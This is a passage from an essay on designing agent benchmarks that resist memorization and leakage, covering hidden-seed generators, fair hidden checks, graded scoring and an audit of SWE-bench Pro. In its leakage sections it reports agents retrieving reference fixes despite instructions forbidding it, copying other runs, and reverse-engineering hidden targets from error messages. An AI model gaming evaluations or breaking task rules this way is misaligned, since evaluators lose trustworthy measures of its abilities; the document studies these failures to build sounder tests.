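The Django login bug shows how this could work in code. The published repair is a two-line early exit for sign-in attempts without a username. A designer could also require the site to log every attempt, including those without a username. If an agent pastes in the remembered repair, the function exits before logging the attempt, and the agent fails. The instructions have to state the new requirement plainly, or the task would have the same fault as the "wide" tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

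The jar problems also show that a failure proves little about ability. The people who got stuck on 14, 39, 8 could certainly subtract 8 from 14. Practice had led them to the wrong method, and they might have solved the problem easily without that practice.

### Models that give the standard answer

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave language models tests similar to Luchins's. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of elementary-school problems. The performance of the best models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, often fell by more than 60%, and letting models reason at length did not seem to help. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants with different solutions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants, often confidently repeating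 a solution that no longer fitted.

A question's format alone can trigger the familiar response. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that sounded like riddles but had a plain, literal answer. The models still treated 49.7% of them as having a trick, compared with 82.7% of genuine riddles. They evidently distinguished the two kinds of question to some extent, but not reliably.

A model can fail a changed task for many reasons, so it helps to count separately how often it gives the answer that would have been right under the old rule. *MatheMagic* (2025) does this with arithmetic problems whose rules it alters. Even the larger models, such as Qwen 32B, gave the ordinary-arithmetic answer more often than chance would explain. Unreadable answers can distort this count. One weaker model gave answers in an unreadable format 64.0% of the time with no worked examples and 22.4% of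 the time with 32. Its rate of ordinary-arithmetic answers also peaked with 32 examples, so part of the apparent change in its reasoning was only a change in how many answers the program could read.

A model may also give the old answer because it treats the change as a typo. A person who knows the famous version of a puzzle might do the same, and silently correcting a typo is often helpful in everyday use. *Recitation over Reasoning* therefore also tried a prompt that guaranteed the problems were correct and asked the model to follow them literally. Any designer who changes a rule should include a similar statement, because otherwise the test partly measures how readily the model accepts the question as written.

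It is unclear how far these findings apply to current agents. Most of the models are more than a year old, and they had to answer without testing their solutions. An agent that can carry out the pouring steps will see that it has 9 units and needs 6. In a task with a changed rule and good feedback, fixation may only slow an agent down. *Recitation over Reasoning* also found a correlation of about 0.72 between models' scores on the original and the changed problems, so general ability still mattered a great deal on problems designed to make memorized answers fail.

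### Relabelling with a hidden seed

Writing 149 variants by hand takes time. A generator is a program that turns a random number, called the seed, into a new version of a task. While the seed stays secret, nobody can publish the answer in advance, and each version after the first takes almost no extra work. The designer still needs a way to grade every version, and the generator must not reveal its structure in files that the agent can read.

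*Discovery or Recall?*, an anonymous account of experiments with quantum circuits, shows that a random instance can match the remembered one by accident. In one experiment, a language model had to design a circuit that classifies tic-tac-toe positions. The circuit has nine inputs, one for each cell of the board, and the model could place gates that join any three of them. A good design puts these gates on the eight winning lines (three rows, three columns and two diagonals). The instructions never mentioned the game, and the experimenters shuffled the cell numbers, so a model that guessed the game and used the lines it remembered would put its gates in the wrong places.

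Nine cells make 84 possible triples, and eight of these are winning lines. After a random shuffle, each line is equally likely to end up on any of the 84 triples, so it has an 8 in 84 chance of matching a memorized line. With eight lines, the average number of matches is 8 × 8 / 84 ≈ 0.76.

The experimenters' shuffle left one familiar winning line intact, the diagonal 2-4-6. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put 12 of its 18 three-way gates (67%) on true winning lines, compared with 9.5% for random placement. This is weak evidence of discovery, because seven of the twelve were on 2-4-6. The search also copies gates from one design to the next, so the twelve came from only three separate choices. The result was no longer statistically significant once the experimenters counted each triple once and allowed for the models' preference for well-connected inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 put 56 of its 180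 gates on the other diagonal, 0-4-8, which was no longer a winning line after the shuffle.

Since the average is below one, at least 23% of all shuffles must leave no coincidence at all. A designer can draw shuffles at random and keep the first one that passes. Swapping two pairs of numbers is enough:

```
0 1 2         4 8 2
3 4 5   →     3 0 5
6 7 8         6 7 1
```

None of the rows, columns or diagonals on the right is a winning line on the left. In a different version of the task, the experimenters used another numbering that runs clockwise around the edge and ends in the centre, and the grid on the right shares no lines with that one either. It is worth checking every numbering that a model might know. When no lines overlap, a model that places its gates purely from memory scores zero, which is worse than guessing.

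The same precaution applies to any generator. In *MatheMagic*, ordinary arithmetic gives a wrong answer to most problems but not all, and a designer could discard the problems it still answers correctly. A hidden seed can't keep the type of task unfamiliar, though. A model that has seen enough shuffled boards may learn to expect them. This matters only if the evaluation's claim rules out remembered methods.

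### Unfamiliar programming languages

A designer can also keep the problem the same and change the form in which the agent must answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does this with esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck programs are written with a few punctuation marks that move a pointer and change numbers in memory. Befunge-98 code lies on a grid and can run in four directions. The benchmark's 80 problems are short and ordinary, such as sorting a list of integers, and models solve all of them in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98.

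Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of the languages, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Befunge-98. Each agent could now edit files and run its programs as often as it liked, and it had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem. Taken alone, the earlier result looks like strong evidence that the models had memorized Python programs and couldn't do much else.

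| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | Average over four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The six agents' scores are within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but span 88 points in the esoteric languages. Agents with almost the same SWE-bench score can therefore differ widely in how well they cope with an unfamiliar language. These results don't establish that recall raises the weaker agents' SWE-bench scores, because the two tests also require different kinds of work.

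The strongest agents avoided writing the language directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. When they banned it, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Telling weaker agents about the strategy hardly helped. Giving them a small library of working Python helpers raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

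So the agents handled an unfamiliar format by turning it into a familiar one, and they already knew the sorting methods they needed. This is exactly the skill an agent needs to work with a company's private configuration language, but it is poor evidence that the agent can solve new kinds of problems. The languages aren't wholly new to the models either, since all are public and Brainfuck dates from 1993. Sharma and colleagues found far less public code in these languages than in ordinary ones, but they do not claim that the models had seen none.

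### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The score depends on how many moves an agent needs on each level compared with a typical successful human. An agent that takes ten times as many moves gets 1% for the level, so a score near 100% means playing about as efficiently as people do.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results looked very different by early December. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, come from ARC Prize.

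| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setup is the software around the model, and it determines what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official setup, according to The Decoder.

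Without OpenAI's additions to the setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the models themselves must have changed a good deal. With the additions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits that score to the setup, which is fair only for the last 37 points.

Recall of published solutions can't easily explain the rise, because the foundation has never published the scored games. It does send them to the developers' servers during testing and acknowledges a small risk of leaks. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of the levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It was clearly working out unfamiliar games, since its notes contain a shorthand it had devised to keep track of each game's rules.

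The scores don't show how much a model has practised on similar games. The foundation described how a developer could train a model on large numbers of generated lookalikes, and said that its official leaderboard would focus on systems without special preparation. But it can only access a general-purpose model through an interface, so it can't inspect the training. Comparing the model with people doesn't reveal how much it practised either, because the human players had not prepared, and someone who had played a thousand such games would probably beat the human median too. The private games differ from the public ones, which limits what a developer can gain by copying the public set, though a sufficiently varied collection of invented games might cover both.

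The low scores in March were just as hard to interpret. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. Some of the early failures therefore came from lacking a good strategy or a place to keep track of things, and a single percentage could not distinguish those failures from an inability to learn the rules.

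According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If today's best models do badly on it, the reason might be that they were trained on tasks resembling ARC's earlier ones, or that inventing something is harder. A better test would use new games with a different kind of display and different controls that untrained people find exactly as hard as the current games. A model that had learned how to explore an unfamiliar game should do about as well on the new games as on the current ones, while a model that had mainly practised ARC-style grids should do worse.

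## Writing hidden checks that accept any valid solution

An agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game either finishes the level or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the result. Most tasks have no such built-in measure of success, so the designer has to write a hidden check. If the task comes from a public project, a careless check can give more credit for remembering the original solution than for being able to do the work.

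### How a narrow check rewards memory

Suppose that two agents are equally good programmers and both attempt the Django task about blocking new records on an editing page. Each builds a working feature in 80% of its attempts. The hidden tests require the parameter name `edit_only`, which the instructions leave out. One agent remembers Django's later code and uses that name 95% of the time. The other has to invent a name. It arrives at `edit_only` 25% of the time and otherwise chooses something equally sensible, such as `allow_new`. An attempt passes only if the feature works and the name matches:

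pass rate = P(feature works) × P(name matches, given that the feature works)

With these invented figures, the agent that remembers Django passes 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the time, and the other passes 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of the time. They are equally good at the work, so memory accounts for the whole 56-point difference. If a fifth of an evaluation's tasks had a test like this, and the agents tied on the rest, the agent that remembers Django would score about 11 points higher overall.

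The gap disappears if the instructions state the name, because both agents then pass 80% of the time. It also disappears if the tests don't depend on the name. Other programmers have to type a parameter's name, so the instructions should state it, as a real client would. Tests shouldn't depend on the name of an internal helper such as Pylint's `get_annotation`, because other programmers never need it.

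Discarding the tasks that no model can pass still leaves some tasks with overly narrow checks in the evaluation, because a model that remembers the project will pass them and make them look solvable.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose tests often had this fault. Over eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too.

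An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task and could run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. They also had access to the project's code, which often makes a vague instruction clear. A researcher read the agents' findings and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they used the automated analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate is about 30%.

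OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. The last column of the table is an inference from OpenAI's definitions, not one of its findings.

| Fault | What is wrong | Which agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the instructions don't specify | One that remembers the original code |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | One that remembers what the original change did |
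| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | One that follows its memory instead of the instructions |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | One that stops early |

Misleading instructions are probably the worst of these for measuring skill, because an agent fails if it does exactly what it was told.

The two reviews agreed reasonably well. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task. But both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find faults that the filter had missed. The filter may well have missed some low-coverage tests, since a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers found low-coverage tests in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only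 4.1%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that on the older SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs.

The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes. If only 531 tasks are sound, as the agents' review implies, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Low-coverage tests, which are easy to pass, can explain about 30 of those. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks whose faults should have made them hard or impossible, or about 36 by the engineers' figures. The model may have guessed the missing details from the project's conventions, remembered them or looked them up. Lookup is a real possibility, since Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in most of its successful runs on this benchmark. Some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought.

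OpenAI says the faults arise because maintainers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the contributor, and have no reason to allow for other ways of making that change. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Four kinds of check

A check can accept any valid solution if it depends only on what the solution does or achieves. Designers can write such a check in four main ways.

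A behavioural test runs the submitted program and compares what it does with what the instructions require. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for zstd, a compression tool. The test compresses some random data and has the program check whether the archive is intact, then overwrites one byte and repeats the check. The program must accept the first archive and reject the second, but it can be written in any language and split across any number of files.

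A property check tests conditions that every valid answer must meet, which is useful when there are too many valid answers to list. For a program that sorts a list, the output must be in order and must contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. For a delivery plan, the conditions might be that a van visits every address once and that no van carries more than it can hold.

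A check can also run the submission and a trusted reference program on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) had an AI system redesign a small circuit for multiplying matrices. The check simulated the new circuit on random numbers and on extreme ones, such as all inputs at their maximum, and required every output bit to match the reference program's. The accepted design used 77.7% less energy per operation than the original and had a very different internal layout. This kind of comparison covers only the inputs tested. For example, the new circuit relies on receiving its weights in blocks of exactly eight cycles, which is how the test always supplied them. The comparison can also be too strict if the reference program returns only one of several correct answers. If two routes are equally short, the check should compare their lengths rather than their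 stops.

The designer can also measure how good a valid solution is on fresh instances of the problem. One task in *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks the agent to speed up an attention routine, a calculation used inside language models. The agent can time its work with a local script, but the final check uses inputs the agent hasn't seen and measures speed only if the results are correct. The starting code took about 750 milliseconds, and the human-written reference took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced this to 18 milliseconds, an improvement that a check for similarity to the reference code could not have credited.

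### ProgramBench and MirrorCode

ProgramBench applies behavioural tests to whole programs. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a finished program and its user documentation, and has to write new source code for a program that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video toolkit FFmpeg. The agent can run the original as often as it likes, but it has no internet access and can't inspect the contents of the program file. It can use any programming language and code structure.

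Yang and colleagues produced the hidden tests mostly by machine:

1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the original program, including its source code, and wrote tests of things that a user could observe, such as printed text, new files and error codes. It also reused suitable tests from the project, which make up about a fifth of the total.
2. The agent measured which lines of the original code its tests had run, and wrote more tests to reach the others.
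3. A separate program flagged weak tests for rewriting. A test was weak if, for example, it checked only that the program finished without an error, accepted either of two outputs, or searched for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters.
4. The researchers ran every test on the original program several times and discarded any that did not pass consistently. They also discarded any test that a dummy program could pass.

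This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The rewriting cut the average share of tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was lower for some of the largest programs. The tests reached 47% of FFmpeg's code, while FFmpeg's own behavioural tests reached 59%, so an incomplete copy of FFmpeg could pass more easily than the average coverage suggests.

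The design largely avoids the `edit_only` problem, because an agent can find out what a test expects by running the same command on the original program. Yang and colleagues also looked for tests that used undocumented options and found none. In five programs, including a calculator and a map-projection library, the output could have depended on how the original rounds its numbers, but no test required a solution to match that rounding.

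Among the 207 attempts that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median agent-written program had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15. This is good evidence that the tests don't depend on the original's structure.

A task counts as solved only if every test passes. In May 2026, none of nine models solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models didn't reach 95% on any task. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

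A program must pass every test to solve a task, which is a severe standard. One that passes 95% of 770 tests still fails about 38. Yang and colleagues argue that the tasks are solvable because the original program passes every test, but they had no independently written program that did. Without one, it is hard to know how many of the failures come from unreasonable tests.

Memory can help in ProgramBench as well. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so some tests probably cover cases that a user would seldom think to try. Any agent can discover the right behaviour by running the original program, but one that remembers the source code has a better idea of which cases exist. Yang and colleagues tried to make recall harder by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original. The two Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, three GPT models improved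 by 4.2 points each, and the rest hardly changed. These results are weak evidence about recall, because a model can translate remembered logic into another language, and the rule may have led some models to choose a language they use better.

MirrorCode, a similar benchmark from Adamczewski and colleagues at Epoch AI, uses more cautiously chosen programs. According to Yang and colleagues, its makers vetted four programs by hand and kept to ones that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild under similar constraints. They wanted programs whose documentation and behaviour came close to a full specification. Yang and colleagues decided against selecting behaviour this way because they found that separating meaningful behaviour from accidents of the implementation can be very subjective and is impractical for a large number of programs. For example, the eighth decimal place is irrelevant in most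 programs but matters in one that steers a satellite. Selecting by hand gives more confidence that each task is fair, but it is slow and relies more on the designer's judgement. MirrorCode's makers presented their preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The choice of programs and pass mark may explain the contrast with ProgramBench's zero as much as the agents do.

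### Tasks whose best answer is already published

A check can be fair to every valid solution and still fail to show whether an agent discovered its solution or recalled it, as in AutoLab's sorting-network task. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the items at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators are enough to sort three items by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. AutoLab asks for a network that sorts 16 items with as few comparators as possible.

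Mathematicians have proved that a network sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For 16 items there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists, and a computer can try them all in moments. The check therefore accepts every valid network and rejects every invalid one. The score depends on the number of comparators, *m*:

score = (80 − *m*) / (80 − 60)

The starting network, a textbook construction, has 80 comparators and scores 0. The best known network has 60 and scores 1. It is published, so it may be in a model's training data.

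In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a run in which the agent got full marks for submitting the published 60-comparator network, with no sign of a search in the run's record. They classed the score as misleading because it would normally suggest that the agent had discovered a good network. Xu and colleagues might reply that their task description mentions reproducing the published networks as one way to solve the task. The score is adequate evidence that an agent can supply a good sorting network, but it is no evidence that the agent can discover one.

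The other models' scores suggest that this agent was not unusual. The formula lets us work out the comparators in each model's best run of three:

| Best score | Comparators | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro |
| 0.85 | 63 | GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| 0.75 | 65 | Hunyuan 3 Preview |
| 0.00 | No improvement, or no valid network | MiniMax M2.7 |

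Sixty-three is the size of another textbook network, Batcher's odd-even merge sort. Nine of the eleven best runs produced a network the same size as a published one. If the agents had been removing comparators one at a time, some should have ended with 61, 62 or 64. The scores don't prove how any agent found its network, and programming the merge sort from its general description takes some skill, but most of the models probably relied on a construction they knew.

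No scoring formula can make this task a test of discovery. A threshold of 60 comparators rewards recall of the published network, and a threshold of 59 may be impossible to meet, so the designer has to change the problem. A hidden seed could assign a different weight to each of the 120 possible pairs of positions, and the agent would have to find the network with the lowest total weight instead of the fewest comparators. Running a submission on the same 65,536 lists would still prove whether it sorts. The published network would remain valid but would rarely have the lowest total weight. An agent could still submit it unchanged or improve on it, so the score needs to distinguish between the two.

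### Scoring the improvement over the standard method

A pass mark rewards an improvement only if it turns a failing solution into a passing one. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this limitation with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. If a model passes a contest by matching the median human contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40, and the ten best models are statistically indistinguishable. Yet nearly half of all runs beat that median contestant, and the contest points separate the same ten models into three groups.

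Raising the pass mark only moves the problem. When Dong and colleagues required a model to match the contest's winner, some of the newest models separated again, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on everything. They recommend a graded score:

score = *G* × min(3, max(0, ln(*J* / *J*₀) / ln(*J*₁ / *J*₀)))

*J* is the quantity measured for the submission, such as its cost or running time. *J*₀ is the value that scores 0, and *J*₁ is the reference's value, which scores 1. The gate, *G*, is 1 if the submission is valid and 0 if it isn't, so an invalid submission scores 0 even if its cost or running time is low.

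Suppose the task is to plan delivery routes for a set of addresses drawn from a hidden seed. The standard method produces routes that cost 120, the reference solution costs 100, and the agent's routes cost 108. The agent's score is

ln(120/108) / ln(120/100) = 0.105 / 0.182 = 0.58

An agent that reproduces the standard method scores 0, because ln(120/120) = 0. One that finds routes costing 95 scores 1.28, more than the reference. The score is capped at 3, which here would require a cost below about 69.

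Placing the zero at the standard method is stricter than the approach of Dong and colleagues, who usually place it at a weak performance, such as that of a contestant in the bottom quarter. Their choice works for ranking models, but it gives credit for recall. If the zero were a naive plan costing 200, an agent that recited the standard method would score 0.74, and the agent with the better routes would score 0.89. Most of both scores would come from a method anyone can look up.

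A score can be even more generous if doing nothing doesn't score zero. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark for planning and optimization work, compares each valid solution with an expert's on the same hidden objective. In its two investment tasks, the quality score is the agent's final wealth divided by the expert's. If the expert earned a 20% return, an agent that left the money untouched would score 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

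Dong and colleagues use the logarithm so that equal percentage improvements earn equal credit. Cutting a cost from 120 to 108 earns as much credit as cutting it from 108 to 97.2, and the score is the same whether the costs are in dollars or euros. The upper limit stops one task from dominating the average. The designer should drop tasks on which the reference barely beats the standard method. If the reference above had cost 119, routes costing 118 would score 2.0 for a difference that might be due to luck.

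The choice of scoring formula still affects the results. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, two tasks contributed 22.1% of the total when the score was the share of time saved, but 38.4% when it was an uncapped logarithm. The two best agents and the worst ranked the same on both scales, but the order of the agents between them changed. A designer should therefore publish the raw measurements along with the scores, and avoid drawing strong conclusions from a narrow lead.

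Graded scores also require a quantity to measure, and some tasks have none. The `kernS` function, for example, either works or crashes. Dong and colleagues found a suitable quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled. Where one exists, models that all pass can still differ widely. On a Terminal-Bench task about speeding up a financial calculation, every run by three models passed, but Claude Opus 5 reached a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models, about the same as the reference solution.

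A positive score means the agent beat the method the designer considered standard, but the agent may remember a better one. The designer should look for the strongest published method that an agent could reproduce, run it on the same instances and the same machine, and record the date, because someone may publish a better method soon after.

### A validation routine

Before using a check, the designer can test it on submissions already known to be right or wrong. This would have revealed most of the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

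1. Run the reference solution repeatedly, and read the tests for hidden randomness. The zstd test overwrites the middle byte of the archive with the value 255. The data are random, so about once in 256 runs that byte is already 255, the archive stays intact, and a correct program fails. A designer would need about 765 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing this happen, but anyone reading the code can spot it. Fixing the random seed removes the problem.

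2. Collect several correct solutions from people who have seen only the instructions, and confirm that all of them pass. If a correct solution fails, either the instructions leave something out or the test requires too much. A handful may not be enough. If a check wrongly rejects 30% of correct solutions, five independent ones will all pass 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and eight will all pass 6% of the time. AI agents can supply some of the solutions cheaply, but not if they remember the project. GPT-5.2 would have approved the `edit_only` test.

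3. Write plausible wrong solutions and confirm that they fail. They should include the untouched starting files, an empty answer, a repair that handles only the example in the instructions, and a correct answer with one small error. If the task changes a familiar rule, the familiar solution belongs here too. Ganesan describes a good set for a problem about error-correcting codes, in which the answer is a list of 16-digit binary words. Four valid lists had to receive their known values. The checker had to reject six invalid ones, including a list with one digit flipped, a list with a duplicate and a list with one word too many.

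4. Take two valid solutions, one clearly better than the other, and confirm that the better one scores higher. This sounds too obvious to need doing. Yet in one of Ganesan's three fully automated runs, the score pointed the wrong way, and neither the test cases nor two further reviews by AI agents caught it.

5. Ask someone to cheat. Xu and colleagues had an agent look for ways to score well without doing the work, and they repaired or removed every task where it succeeded. In Ganesan's system, a program runs each suspected exploit through the checker again, so nobody has to take the agent's word for it.

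6. Give a few submissions and the instructions to a reviewer who has never seen the check, and compare the verdicts. A disagreement often means that the designer's idea of the task never made it into the instructions.

For the delivery task, the list of test submissions might look like this:

| Submission | Cost | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference routes | 100 | Valid, 1.00 |
| Reference routes driven in reverse, if distances are the same both ways | 100 | Valid, 1.00 |
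| Another planner's routes, found by a different method | 108 | Valid, 0.58 |
| Standard method | 120 | Valid, 0 |
| Routes with one van overloaded by a single parcel | 99 | Invalid, 0 |
| Routes that skip the most distant address | 96 | Invalid, 0 |

If the gate failed to notice the missing address, the last submission would score 1.22 and beat the reference.

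## Keeping the answer out of the agent's reach

Suppose the designer of the delivery task builds the agent's environment from a project folder and forgets to remove the file containing the reference routes. An agent that opens the file and submits those routes scores 1.00. The hidden check works correctly, since the routes are valid and cost 100, but the score is not evidence that the agent can plan deliveries.

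The agent can't have recalled these routes, because the addresses came from a hidden seed. It looked them up, and lookup can also invalidate a test for recall. Evaluators often test for recall by comparing a model's results on tasks from before its training ended with its results on newer tasks. If the agent can find the published fixes for both sets, it may pass both equally often, which would hide any recall. If it can find only the older fixes, it does better on the older tasks, and the difference looks like recall even if the agent recalled nothing.

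An agent that can't look up an answer may still remember it from training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training a model in simulated environments, including one where it bets on cricket. The model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, which suggests that it remembered some results from its training. To rule that out, the designer would need to use matches played after training ended.

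*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedies it survives. Four of its five types come from training, which may have included the task itself, the documents behind it, the later outcome, or many tasks with the same pattern. In the fifth, the agent gets the answer during the run. Keeping the tasks private prevents only the first type. The fifth depends on what the agent does in a particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance, and whoever runs the evaluation has to check each run for it.

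### Protocol validity

An evaluation has protocol validity, a term from Shao and colleagues, if an agent needs the ability it is meant to test to earn the score. The protocol is everything between the task and the score: what the agent can read and change, which tools and feedback it gets, and how the grader awards credit. A fair hidden check isn't enough for protocol validity, because it ensures only that an agent with the ability can pass.

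What counts as a violation depends on the claim, as it did with the published proof of Erdős Problem 152. An off-limits answer distorts the score only if the agent uses it and the grader gives credit for the result. In one AutoLab task, which asks for a fast program to match records from two tables, the expected results were in a folder the agent could read. The agent wrote a real program and never opened the folder, so its score is sound, though the designer should still move the results.

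When an agent does use such a shortcut, Shao and colleagues measure the damage as the difference between two scores on the same task:

*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it)

If the agent scores 1.00 on the delivery task when it can read the reference routes, and 0.58 after the designer removes them, *G* is 0.42.

### Five sources of leakage

In July 2026, Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agents' runs from 15 benchmarks. They traced the shortcuts they found to five parts of the evaluation protocol, each of which needs its own control.

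| Source | What the agent can obtain | Design control |
|---|---|---|
| Public answers | A published solution | Remove details that identify the original, and block the sites that host it |
| Hidden state | Reference solutions, test data or settings left in the environment | Keep them in a separate environment for grading |
| Generator structure | A regularity that reveals the answer | Shuffle the instances and vary the hidden parameters |
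| Feedback | Clues in scores and error messages | Limit how often and how precisely the agent learns its results |
| The grader | Credit for work it has not done | Check that submissions are valid, reset the grader between runs and try to fool it |

Removing names and links from a task is a weak defence against agents looking up public answers. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, masked the identity of each source project, yet 31% of runs in an early version retrieved the original pull request. Another 6% copied from other agents' earlier attempts, because the agents shared a machine. The benchmark then gave every run a fresh environment and cut off all network access except to the model providers.

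In coding tasks, the information to hide is often the project's own history, which can contain the later fix. *AuraForge* (2026) reports 5,174 runs on security tasks in which agents had access to the history and the network. The instructions prohibited retrieving the reference solution, but agents did so in 16% of runs, and one model in up to 40%. The researchers now supply each project as a single snapshot without history, block the network while the agent works, and add the security tests only afterwards, in a fresh environment.

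Blocking one route to a fix is not enough if the agent can reach it by another. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about web search and project history, and adds that an agent consulting the history is doing what any sensible developer would, so the fault lies in the environment. Designers also have to inspect the finished environment for every task, because a clean-up script may miss some. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software preparing one set of tasks had removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages.

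Feedback can leak an answer even if the agent doesn't search for it. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 environments returned some form of the reference to the model, mostly in feedback text, in extra data attached to a tool's output, or in error messages. A harmless-looking score can also reveal too much if the agent sees it often enough. In EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, an agent reconstructed hidden targets from error reports over more than 400 submissions. For the delivery task, the designer could tell the agent whether its routes are valid and withhold the reference cost until the end.

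Unlike the other four sources, faults in the grader need not reveal any answer. One benchmark gave full marks to an empty summary of a book chapter. A timing test that reuses its warm-up inputs in the measured run can reward a program that just stores its first answers, so the inputs should change between the two. Angulo and colleagues exclude these faults from their definition of contamination because the remedy is a better grader, and isolation would not help.

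### When the order of the columns gives away the answer

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables influence which. Suppose a table records rainfall, wet pavements and pedestrian falls for each of a thousand days. All three tend to rise together. The hard part of the task is finding the direction of influence, because the correlation between rain and wet pavements is the same whichever one causes the other.

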